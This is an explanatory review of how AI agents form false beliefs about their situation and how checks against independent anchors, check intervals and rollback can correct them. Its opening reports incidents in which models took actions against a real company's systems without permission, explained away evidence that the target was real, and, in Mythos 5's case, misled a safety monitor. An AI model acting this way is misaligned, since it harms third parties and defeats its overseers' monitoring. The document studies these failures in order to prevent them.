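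Mythos 5's account also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, a separate model that reads records and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The run ended because the session timed out while Mythos 5 was still working on its plan.

#### The other two models

After its assigned target shut down, an internal research model used about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it could reach was real. A security certificate matched the genuine one exactly, but one reply seemed to come back too fast for a real connection. The model decided it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet.

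Here too, separate copies read the evidence differently, judging 66% of it to be a sign of the real internet, compared with 31% in the original run. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time. A bias toward finishing the task probably contributed. When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end an impossible task without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of finding its target down.

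The error ended much later in the run, when the model recognized the name of a real company and stopped. This was partly luck, since in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the name was nearly identical to the fictional target's and the model could reach it from the exercise network. When asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission. It almost never raised the question of permission unprompted. Further proof that the company was real made little difference to its behaviour, but a notice that access was forbidden cut its rate of further action from about 69% to 23%. The analysed run ended when the company's system stopped responding.

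An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, in the fourth incident, made a similar assumption. Anthropic has studied that case less closely.

#### When the suspicion is right

A model that correctly guesses it is in a test doesn't necessarily perform well. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 ran the simulated shop in *Vending-Bench 2*. The model knew that it was in a test. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were exam questions, and the benchmark does include both. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it came 12th. It is unclear whether its suspicion made it order cautiously.

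### How common are such errors?

We can't tell from these cases what usually happens when an agent is wrong about its own situation. People wrote them up because they were strange or harmful, and harmless false beliefs rarely get reported.

Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incident as severe as the four. Using four in 481 million as the failure rate would understate it, because most of those records didn't combine a false statement about the setting with an open route to the internet, and Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, not for false beliefs in general. The 75% from the research model's replays would overstate the rate, because it is the chance of one wrong conclusion for one model that was already in an unusual position.

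The shop experiments don't show how often agents make these mistakes either. Project Vend had one episode of identity confusion in about a month, and Anthropic warns against generalizing from it. Backlund and Petersson ran each model only five times, and they describe striking runs but don't count how many involved an agent misjudging a delivery.

### Anchors not consulted and anchors explained away

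| Agent | How the error began | Available anchor | What the agent did with it | What ended the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | One check, made too early | Storage inventory | Never looked again | Nothing |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A failed attempt to restock | Date on an email | Overlooked it at first | A second look |
| Claudius | An invented conversation | Instructions and employees | Argued, then invented a reason | A false explanation |
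| Mythos 5 | False instructions | Certificates, dates and websites | Read them as staging | Nothing |
| Research model | False instructions | Its own tests | Read too many as staging | A company's name |
| Opus 4.7 | A matching name | Someone who could confirm permission | Almost never asked | Nothing |

None of these errors grew by small, regular amounts, as odometry error does. Claudius and the Sonnet agent that contacted the FBI come closest, because one false belief led to another, but each new belief was a jump. A check for slow drift would have had little to measure.

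The more useful difference is how the agents treated their anchors. Haiku and Opus 4.7 didn't consult the source that would have corrected them, while Mythos 5 repeatedly saw the evidence and explained it away.

Similar questions had very different effects on these two errors. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who had given it permission, and whether that covered a real company's systems, it conceded every time that it had no permission. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to 2% or less without new evidence. The models and questions differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, prompting an agent to check a fixed reference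 point probably helps much more if the agent hasn't already built an explanation for what it will find.

Even a clear instruction became less effective within a few turns. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

Mythos 5 reliably dropped its original plan when a line of text stated outright that the system was live on the public internet and not a copy. In 22% of replays, though, the model then looked for a simulated system to use instead. Anthropic could write that line because it already knew the system was live.

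## What can serve as an agent's landmark, and does checking against it work?

On a real job, an agent usually has nobody to ask who already knows the answer, so the agent or the software around it has to choose a landmark and check against it. Landmarks differ in how easily an error in the agent's running account can also affect them.

### Ranking the anchors by independence

The table runs from the least independent anchor to the most independent.

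| Anchor | What it shares with the running account | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own notes | Nearly everything, since the agent wrote both | A date misread before the agent wrote the note |
| A second pass by the same model | The model, and usually the same text | A gap in the model's knowledge |
| A different model | Usually the same text | Anything that the text leaves out |
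| A log written by ordinary code | Only the agent's choice of actions | A change that someone else made later |
| A fresh query of a file, database or test | The choice of query and the reading of the reply | A question that no file answers |
| A person | Whatever that person learned from the agent | An error hidden by the agent's own summary |

No study has compared all six on the same task, so this order is an inference from how each one works. The order also depends on which belief the agent is checking. A log of sent messages is close to the best possible anchor for "I have already sent the email", but a log may be out of date for "the file is still there".

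Comparing an agent's notes with its summary is like comparing a Roomba's wheel readings with its gyroscope, which catches a slipping wheel but not an error that both instruments share. Rereading the notes can catch a figure copied wrongly into the summary. But if the agent misread a supplier's email on the first day, the notes, summary and plan all contain the same wrong delivery date. Checking the storage inventory again is like sighting a landmark, because the number of boxes in storage doesn't depend on what the agent wrote down.

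A second check helps much less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Wang and colleagues calculate the chance that both checks miss an error by multiplying the first check's miss rate by the second's miss rate on errors the first missed. If two checks each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% get through. If the second uses the same text as the first and misses 80% of the errors the first missed, 16% get through, compared with 20% for the first check alone.

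This is why a different model ranks only a little above the same one. Wang and colleagues cite Zanolini's study of automated monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on evidence they shared. At equal safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

A person is at the bottom of the table because people can know things that no file contains, such as whether the agent has permission to do something. But a person who reads only the agent's summary is hardly more independent than the agent's notes. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident but missed silent defects because their generic checks couldn't reveal them.

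### Can a model check itself?

Researchers have argued for years about whether a model can improve its work with a second pass. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reviews that finding and later criticism of the field. Some earlier successes at self-correction had relied on researchers' knowledge of the right answers, which an agent on a real job doesn't have.

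Work from 2025 was more favourable to self-correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors into models' reasoning and found that the models could recover from them, even without special training in reasoning. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that correction methods could raise accuracy, especially on complex problems, but added little for models that already reasoned at length.

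Stav and colleagues asked five models to answer several kinds of task and then revise their answers. The gains were largest on SAT problems, which ask for true and false values that satisfy a logical formula and are hard to solve but easy to check. Mistral Large's accuracy rose from 35% to 65%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. On average, the second pass removed about two-thirds of the errors, and no model turned a right answer into a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

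The second pass improved the five models' average result on every benchmark, but the gains were usually smaller where answers were harder to check, and a few models did worse there. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a wrong answer to a right one on 12.75% of the multiple-choice questions in a difficult reasoning benchmark, and a right answer to a wrong one on 13.25%. In the word game Codenames, it changed its first clue on about 99% of turns and its score fell, while the other four models' scores rose.

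The blanket verdict of 2023 no longer holds, but the later results don't make a second pass a good landmark. In a SAT problem, the formula is in the prompt and doesn't depend on the model's first answer, so the model has something fixed to check against. But an agent that wrongly believes a delivery has arrived can't correct itself by thinking harder, because reflection can't supply a fact that the agent has never observed, or one that has changed since it last looked. *Ask the World Before Acting* (Song and Cai, 2026) makes this argument about long-running agents.

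### Progression of States

A second pass can still help if it compares a belief with raw output that the agent has already received. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, built a system around this idea called Progression of States. Instead of choosing each action from the whole history, the agent works from a written belief with four parts:

- **World state.** The people and objects that matter to the task, the condition of each, and the relations between them. Conditions and relations carry a source and a confidence level, with supporting evidence where there is any.
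- **Goal.** What the task requires and what counts as finishing it.
- **Epistemic gaps.** What the agent still needs to find out.
- **Achievement gaps.** What the agent still needs to change.

At each step, the agent picks an action aimed at one open gap, sees the result and drafts a new belief. A validator called the Belief Sentinel then checks the new and changed entries for contradictions, either between entries, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, or with the latest observation or earlier evidence. The agent receives a list of possible problems and revises the draft before adopting it.

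A separate test looks for agents that keep acting without getting anywhere, which Luo and colleagues call belief trapping. It covers the last eight updates:

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of gaps open at the start of that window that stayed open throughout, calculated for whichever kind of gap gives the lower health score. S is the share of updates with no progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the world state repeats. The alarm goes off when health falls to 0.25 or below. If every gap has stayed open, six updates out of eight without progress are enough to trigger the alarm.

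The alarm doesn't identify which belief is false, so it works more like the rule in the Karlsson patent that loads the whole map after a long time without a match. In one software-failure case, the agent couldn't tell whether a database or processing inside the inventory service was slowing requests, and it kept searching the same logs. After the alarm, the system prompted it to stop repeating itself and look for evidence that would separate the two explanations. The agent's next three actions achieved little, but it then checked processor activity, changed its belief and diagnosed the failure correctly.

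#### Results by model

Luo and colleagues tested the system with three models on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (134 household tasks), LOCA-Bench (525 office and data tasks), RCA-100 (103 software failures to diagnose) and a sample of ClinDiag (604 medical cases). The figures below are percentages of cases completed or diagnosed correctly.

| Model | Version | ALFWorld | LOCA-Bench | RCA-100 | ClinDiag |
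|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Full history | 62.7 | 43.6 | 24.3 | 38.9 |
| | Progression of States | 88.8 | 56.4 | 38.8 | 45.0 |
| | Without validation | 73.9 | 44.6 | 31.1 | 44.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | Full history | 81.3 | 69.7 | 36.9 | 49.2 |
| | Progression of States | 94.0 | 74.3 | 51.5 | 54.8 |
| | Without validation | 91.8 | 67.4 | 48.5 | 54.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Full history | 93.3 | 62.9 | 32.0 | 46.9 |
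| | Progression of States | 97.0 | 70.9 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| | Without validation | 94.8 | 62.7 | 47.6 | 51.5 |

The full system outperformed the full history in every case, and it also outperformed the four other context-management methods tested. On ALFWorld, the weakest model, Qwen3.7-Plus, gained the most, at 26 points. Removing validation reduced that gain by 15 points. GLM-5.3 had little room to improve and completed only five more of the 134 tasks.

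LOCA-Bench gives the clearest evidence for checking. When models wrote down an explicit belief without validation, two did slightly worse than with the plain history, and the third did only one point better. Writing down a belief therefore barely helped there unless something checked it. But on ClinDiag, validation added less than one point for every model.

Removing the trapping alarm and the recovery that follows it lowered Qwen3.7-Plus's ALFWorld score to 73.1%. Removing validation caused a drop of about the same size, so validation is only part of the explanation.

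On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, the method raised average token use per case from 356,000 to 1.8 million, or 5.06 times as many. The agent used fewer tokens than before, but the validator used 822,000 and maintaining the belief took another 697,000. All the methods had the same limit on actions but not on tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how a plain agent would do with five times as many tokens as it usually uses.

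The validator runs on the same model as the agent and reads the same interaction record, so it is among the least independent anchors in the table. It probably works as well as it does because the record includes the environment's replies. When the agent opens a drawer in ALFWorld, the game lists what is inside, and the validator can compare that list with the agent's belief. This is like checking a landmark already in the camera's view. The validator can't catch an error if the agent never looked in the right place, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped checking its inventory in *Vending-Bench*.

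### Repairing a map from its own contradictions

The work closest to the Roomba comparison is *Constructing coherent spatial memory in LLM agents through graph rectification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which was inspired by SLAM. In it, language models read text and build a map of places joined by directions. A wrong direction early on may cause no visible problem until much later, when two routes put different rooms in the same spot, which resembles loop closure.

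In the researchers' example, one route runs from room B through C to D, and another from B through E, G and H to I. The map puts D and I in the same place because the direction from E to G is wrong, but nothing is wrong with D or I themselves. The repair works backwards:

1. Ordinary code finds the conflict and the two routes that lead to it.

2. It goes through the history of the map's construction to find the last point that the two routes share. Every connection added after that point is a suspect.

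3. It ranks the suspects by how many places can be reached through them, how many conflicts they are involved in, and how many of the conflicting routes use them.

4. The language model inspects the highest-ranked connections first and rewrites those it considers wrong. It can also look up why it made a connection, or return to an earlier version of the map.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 42 maps of text-adventure games, which contained 534 conflicts in total. When the models repaired the maps without help, they made things worse:

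| Conflicts left, from 534 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 609 | 874 | 841 |
| Ranked suspects | 396 | 827 | 572 |
| Ranked suspects and version history | 458 | 625 | 837 |

Ranking helped all three models, but only GPT-5.5 ended up with fewer conflicts than it started with. The version history lets a model undo a change, which doesn't help much if the model can't tell which change to undo. It helped Claude and hurt the other two. In a separate test on artificial maps with eight wrong directions, GPT-4.1 produced a conflict-free map 70% of the time without help and 25% of the time with both tools.

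A simple program that deleted every connection involved in a conflict did far better by this measure. It left only 98 conflicts, but it also lost an average of 56 correct connections. The number of conflicts measures only whether the map is internally consistent, so an empty map would get a perfect score.

The repair also misses errors that cause no contradiction. In the same example, the direction from E to another room, J, is wrong too, but no conflict appears because no second route leads to J. Zhang and colleagues call this a silent error. The only way to find it is to go back to E and make a new observation.

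### Writing the prediction down first

A new observation is more useful if the agent has already committed to a prediction. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, and uses ordinary code to require such predictions. The language model can propose a rule about how a game works, but it can't add the rule to the agent's tested beliefs itself. It first has to log a prediction of what an action will do. The code then compares the screen before and after the action, and counts the rule as tested only if the change matches the prediction.

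This is close to the innovation test for a landmark reading. Logging the prediction first also makes it harder to explain away the result. Claude Mythos 5 saw genuine security certificates and then took them as signs of a simulation. If it had been required to describe a real certificate beforehand, code could have recorded the match regardless of what the model said later.

*LAMB* (2026) uses a similar comparison to choose among several beliefs. It stores candidate beliefs in the model's internal numerical representation, predicts the outcome of an action under each, and revises them using feedback from the environment. This is a learned counterpart of the particle filter.

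The case for Arjmandi's system still rests mostly on its design. In 52 runs, no version of the agent completed a level, and neither did the simpler agents used for comparison. No experiment removed the prediction check, so nobody knows how many false beliefs it stopped. The experiments did switch off two other parts of the system. Without its stored plan, the agent went from never abandoning the plan it would have followed to abandoning it at every scored step, though only two runs gave a usable score.

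A false rule can also pass the check if the prediction is too easy. If two rules both imply that a door will stay shut, seeing it shut supports both. The code can be wrong too. A bug once credited 96 clicks in a single run to the wrong object, which blocked a correct rule and made the agent appear to drift when it hadn't. Although code doesn't share the model's habits of reasoning, somebody still has to test it.

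### Asking the environment directly

A fresh query is the most direct equivalent of a Roomba sighting a landmark. Song and Cai describe an agent's beliefs as a list of fields, such as where a key is or whether a tool works. A probe looks up the true value of one field and updates the agent's belief to match, leaving the other fields unchanged. Each probe takes a step the agent could have used on the task.

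They distinguish beliefs about facts that change because of what the agent does, such as which parts of a job it has finished, from beliefs about facts that can change without it, as when someone moves an object or locks a door. The agent's record of its actions can help with the first kind but may be little use for the second. This is the main reason to rank a fresh query above a log, because even a perfect log of the agent's actions doesn't show what anyone else has done since.

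In three simulated environments, Song and Cai's system, EnvProbe, gave a GPT-4o mini agent a substantially more accurate final picture of the world than it had without probing. Greater accuracy doesn't guarantee that an agent will finish its task, because it could spend so many steps checking that it runs out of time to act.

The setup also makes the query easier than it would be on a real job, because the probe returns the true value and the software writes it into the right field. A real agent has to work out which command would answer its question and then interpret the output.

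### Which checks reach which errors?

Even a very independent anchor is useless if it has no bearing on the mistaken belief. Wang and colleagues looked at this in their 95 failed runs. For each run, a language model annotator judged which controls would have both detected the error and been able to act on it.

| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
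| Task requirements fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for stopping when stuck | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

These are judgments about what would have worked. Wang and colleagues didn't rerun the agents with the controls in place, so the table is better for choosing which controls to try than for estimating how much they would help.

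In the table, a judge reading the existing record reaches more errors than a fresh query does, even though the fresh query ranks higher for independence. In most of these runs, the record already contained contradicting evidence that an attentive reader could have found. Many of the errors were also in the plan or the task itself. In some runs, for example, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the question. A fresh query of a file could then return a correct answer to the wrong question, and only the original request would reveal the mistake.

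Recording where each fact came from was the most direct control more often than any other, mainly because agents had invented facts or claimed checks they never made. A rule against storing any fact without a source would have prevented many of these errors. For a Roomba, the equivalent would be not storing a landmark that its camera never saw.

### Who reads the anchor?

An accurate anchor can still fail to help if the model with the false belief also interprets the anchor. There is decent evidence for this. In one of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent acting as verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. They also cite tests by Kraishan in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

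A Roomba has a version of this problem because its software has to decide whether an image matches a stored landmark. The match-quality tests in the Karlsson patent reduce the problem because they don't use the robot's running position estimate.

Agents can get some of the same protection by reading evidence separately from their running account. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of output on its own usually recognized the signs of a real system that the original run had explained away. The model was the same in both cases, so the original run's misreading came largely from the account it had already built. A fresh copy given only the evidence and a neutral question may therefore interpret the evidence better than a stronger model that has read the whole account.

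Checking against evidence doesn't work if the model can't understand the evidence. On ClinDiag, Luo and colleagues found that in many wrong diagnoses, the agent had received correct information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it. A fresh copy of the model would have the same gap. This probably also explains why their validator added so little there, since a wrong diagnosis can be consistent with everything in the record.

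Checking with ordinary code avoids both problems when the belief is about an exact value, such as the number of items in stock or whether a test passed. Code is much less useful for a question like "does this company count as part of the exercise?" To check that kind of belief, the agent needs to ask a person, or at least a separate model, and which question it asks matters a lot.

Even when an agent reads its landmark correctly, the check is useful only if it changes both the agent's belief and the action that depends on it. Mythos 5 sometimes admitted that its target might be real and took the next out-of-bounds step anyway. Wang and colleagues found the opposite problem in agents that detected a loop. The agents changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop came back in another form.

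### Correcting the belief does not undo the action

When a Roomba corrects its pose, little harm remains, because it can go back and clean any carpet it missed. When an agent learns that it has paid the wrong supplier, correcting its belief does not recover the money.

El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, deal with what to do after an agent has gone wrong. By "drift" they mean leaving the assigned task, not accumulated error. They distinguish three cases:

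- **The agent only read things, and the cause has gone.** Returning the message history to an earlier point is enough.
- **The agent only read things, but the cause is still there.** For example, a malicious email may still be in the inbox. The restarted agent also needs a warning, or it may fall for the same email again.
- **The agent changed something.** Undoing the message history leaves the change in place, so somebody has to repair it. If it can't be reversed, a person has to take over.

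Their recovery system goes backwards through the record from the point where the trouble seems to have started. A small language model judges whether each step fits the task, and the system stops going back once several steps in a row fit. For each step that doesn't fit, the model lists any changes the agent made and uses the documentation to judge whether they can be undone. The system then either rolls back the message history or writes a report for a person.

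The recovery test used 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, with a malicious instruction inserted into the agent's history. In the first case, a GPT-4o agent scored 35.3% without the malicious instruction and zero with it. Using a specially trained model with 2 billion parameters for recovery raised the score to 27.5%, and using GPT-4o raised it to 32.5%. The small model without that training left the score at zero.

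When the malicious text stayed in place, results depended heavily on the agent that had to use the warning. The small recovery model reached 35.0% with GPT-4o as the agent, compared with 42.5% when there was no malicious instruction, but only 7.5% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 20.0%. Differences of a few points mean little with only 40 tasks. GPT-4o's score without any malicious instruction was seven points higher in the second test than in the first.

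The recovery system relies on an outside detector to supply the error's suspected starting point, so it doesn't detect errors on its own. El Hamraoui and colleagues didn't test recovery in the third case, where the agent had changed something. Their system currently passes those cases to a person instead of trying to reverse the changes.

Rolling back an agent's history can even create a new false belief. If an agent pays a bill and the software then restores the history from before the payment, the agent's record shows the bill as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again. Wang and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated this failure in existing rollback software. They also cite UndoBench, by Sah and colleagues, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

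A record that the rollback doesn't touch helps here. Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark by Li in which duplicates fell from 28% to 4% when each change carried a unique key that let the receiving system recognize repeats.

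## How often should an agent check?

Checking after every step can use more resources than it saves by preventing errors. Progression of States, which validates the agent's belief at every step, used about five times as many tokens as an ordinary agent on one benchmark. But the longer an agent goes without checking, the more work it may base on a false belief. The best interval is a compromise between the resources used for checking and the work wasted on undetected errors.

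### Timers and warning signs

A triggered check runs when something looks wrong, such as an error message or a command the agent keeps repeating. A timed check runs after a set number of steps, even if everything looks fine. The Roomba design by Romanov and colleagues uses both.

*Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* describes a system that fails at a random time but shows no symptoms until later. Inspections cost money but can find the failure before symptoms appear. If the delay is short, inspecting early gains little. Silent divergence is the extreme case, because symptoms never appear. A check triggered by symptoms then never runs, so the agent finds the error only if it checks for some other reason, the simplest being that enough steps have passed.

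### The best interval

Suppose a check costs c tokens, divergences begin at random at a rate of λ per step, and each step taken with an undetected divergence wastes h tokens. The agent checks every τ steps, and for now each check finds and corrects any divergence. Checking then costs c/τ per step. A divergence is equally likely to begin anywhere between two checks, so it lasts τ/2 steps on average, a result that *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also gives for machines. Adding the two costs gives:

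cost per step = c/τ + λhτ/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −c/τ² + λh/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

τ = √(2c/(λh))

With c = 2,000 tokens, one divergence per 200 steps and h = 1,600 tokens, the best interval is about 22 steps.

| Steps between checks | Checking, tokens per step | Undetected errors, tokens per step | Total |
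|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| 10 | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| 22 | 91 | 88 | 179 |
| 50 | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| 100 | 20 | 400 | 420 |

Nobody knows λ precisely for a real agent, but the square root in the formula reduces the effect of a bad estimate. If an engineer's estimate of λ is four times too high, the interval will be half as long as it should be, and the total cost will rise by only 25%. A bad estimate of h can be more serious. If a wasted step could mean paying the wrong supplier, h might be 100 times larger, and the best interval would be about two steps.

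The formula also shows how timers and warnings work together. Suppose four out of five divergences produce an error message after an average of five steps, and the fifth is silent. The timer is needed only for the silent ones, which begin once per 1,000 steps, so the best interval is now 50 steps. Timed checks and silent divergences together use 80 tokens per step. The other divergences add about 40, including the checks that their warnings trigger, for a total of 120, compared with 179 for the timer alone. Without a timer, a silent divergence would last until the end of the job, which would waste an average of about 590 tokens per step over 1,000 steps.

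#### The same formula for computer crashes

In 1974, Young derived the same square root for computers in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state that the program can restart from. Saving takes time, but the longer the program runs without saving, the more work it has to repeat after a crash. Young's best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). For an IBM installation with a 15-second save and a failure roughly every 14.7 hours, the interval was 21 minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) derives the formula again and notes that people have used it for fifty years.

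Young's assumption that operators notice a failure almost as soon as it happens doesn't hold when a program keeps running with corrupted data. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) analyses errors of this kind, which are detected only when the software runs a verification.

The best interval is then shorter. *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) explains that a crash comes halfway through an interval on average, so the program loses half an interval's work. A silent error goes unnoticed until the verification at the end, so the program has to repeat the whole interval, and the 2 in the formula disappears. The same applies to an agent that has to go back to its last good check and redo everything since. If each repeated step uses 1,600 tokens, the agent's best interval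 is about 16 steps instead of 22.

A silent error can also get into the saved copy. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues therefore run a reliable check just before each save, so the program always has a clean copy to return to. The equivalent for an agent would be to check its beliefs just before the software replaces old text with a summary.

### When checks miss errors

Real checks sometimes miss. If each one catches a divergence with probability q, the agent needs 1/q checks on average to find it. The divergence lasts τ/2 steps until the first check and another τ for each miss, and the average number of misses is 1/q − 1. Its average length is therefore τ(1/q − 1/2), which gives:

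cost per step = c/τ + λhτ(1/q − 1/2)
τ = √(c/(λh(1/q − 1/2)))

At q = 0.5, the best interval shortens from 22 steps to about 13, and the overhead rises from 179 to 310 tokens per step.

A poor check may still be worth using if it takes few tokens. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues rate a detector that catches a share r of errors by its accuracy, r/(2 − r), divided by the resources it uses. The formula above gives the same factor, r/(2 − r). At r = 0.5 this factor is one third, so a check that catches half the errors is as worthwhile as a perfect one if it uses a third as many tokens. In this example, a 600-token check of this kind every seven steps would use 170 tokens per step in total, slightly fewer than the perfect 2,000-token check.

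These formulas assume that divergences are rare between checks. With 22 steps between checks, the chance of a divergence is about 11%, which is low enough for the assumption to be reasonable. If several divergences often began between checks, the estimate of harm would be too high because it would count the same wasted step more than once.

They also assume that repeated checks miss errors independently, which is much shakier. Suppose a check always catches half of all divergences and can never detect the other half, perhaps because they concern a fact that no file contains. Running the check once on each error would again give q = 0.5. But checking more often doesn't help with the undetectable half, so only the detectable half should affect the timer, and the best interval becomes 32 steps instead of 13. With one undetectable divergence every 400 steps on average, a 1,000-step job has a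 92% chance of at least one, however often the agent checks. To tell the two cases apart, a tester would have to run the check several times on the same error, at different points in the job.

### False alarms

A check can also raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Suppose it does so 5% of the time and never misses a real divergence. With one divergence per 200 steps, 1,000 steps produce roughly:

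| Steps between checks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 34% |
| 22 | 5 | 2 | 71% |

The check is equally good in all three rows, but an agent that checks at every step has many more chances to be wrong about the same five divergences.

If the agent uses 10,000 tokens to reread its files and rebuild its plan after each alarm, needless resets add about 500 tokens per step in the top row and 20 in the bottom row. False alarms add an average of 500 tokens (5% of 10,000) to each check, which raises c from 2,000 to 2,500 and makes the best interval 25 steps.

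An unnecessary reset can also replace a correct belief with a wrong one. In one of the self-correction tests by Stav and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed answers from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right.

False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. If divergences were 100 times rarer, the best interval would be about 224 steps, and even at that interval only 18% of alarms would be real. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues prove that when errors are rare enough, the best schedule omits any detector whose false-alarm rate is fixed. They note that for software that predicts faults, however, catching more faults matters more than avoiding false alarms. This is probably because a false prediction causes only an unnecessary save, while a false detection throws away good work.

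The proof assumes that every alarm sends the program back to its last checkpoint. An agent can save work by checking again before it resets. If the second check is independent and has the same 5% false-alarm rate, then with checks every 22 steps, about 98% of resets will be justified.

### Short rollouts restarted from real states

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, had to choose a similar interval when they trained agents on the predictions of a learned world model. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO). Several earlier methods started each rollout at the beginning of the task. MBPO starts from a state the agent really reached, rolls the model forward k steps, and then restarts from another real state. Each restart removes the accumulated error, like a full reset of a Roomba's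 pose.

Janner and colleagues first derived a lower bound on the agent's real performance. Under its pessimistic assumptions, the best rollout length was zero, which meant not using the model at all. They then measured how well the model predicted the results of behaviour it hadn't been trained on. When they included those measurements in the bound, short rollouts were worthwhile if the model was accurate enough.

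On a simulated hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though keeping them at 1 step still gave much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these trained the agent less well than shorter ones, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to be useful. On a harder simulated robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model did after 3 million.

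MBPO had already stored the real states, so restarting from them took almost no work. A language-model agent on a real job has to do more work for each new observation, so the success of single-step rollouts doesn't mean that it should check at every step.

Later work made the interval vary. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly. The interval formula supports this idea, since work with four times the risk calls for checks twice as often. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to people who supervise agents. Its software works backwards through the agent's plan and picks the checkpoints that should minimize total time, including the time to find mistakes and redo work. In one example, the checkpoints come after steps 2, 3 and 5.

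### Experiments with language-model agents

Few experiments vary how often a language-model agent checks, and none of those below measures how long false beliefs last at each interval.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the formula most directly in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. They gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 calculations with 16-digit numbers, where each result fed into the next. The model got about 4.9% of the steps wrong, and without checks it finished 51 of 100 chains correctly. With checks, a program tested the result every k steps and sent the model back to the last good result if it found an error. The researchers counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 model calls and used earlier data to predict the best interval for each case. The predictions of 4, 8 and 16 steps all matched the measurements.

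This is decent support for the square-root rule, although the match when checks used the most resources is weak evidence, because the full formula puts the best interval there at about 12 steps and rates 8 and 16 almost equally. The program also never made a mistake, which is rare on a real job. Error rates varied sharply between points in the chains, so a constant λ was only an approximation.

Other experiments also found that checking more often eventually stops helping. *Agentic Robot* (2025) had a vision-language model verify a robot's progress every 10, 20 or 50 steps. On long tasks, checking every 20 steps worked better than every 50, but checking every 10 brought no further gain and slowed the runs.

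*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) compared checking every five steps with checking only when the agent thought it had finished. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, the more frequent checks raised the success rate from 46.1% to 46.9%. A better verification method raised it to 54.0% with checks only at the end. On this benchmark, improving the quality of each check (q) helped far more than shortening the interval between checks (τ).

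Very frequent checks can lower success. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a verifier for coding agents ranks alternative actions at selected steps. With one version, the agent solved 72.28% of tasks when the verifier intervened at 0.47% of steps and 67.16% when it intervened at every step. The verifier sometimes ranks the alternatives badly, so each extra intervention may replace a good action with a worse one.

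#### Timed against event-driven checks

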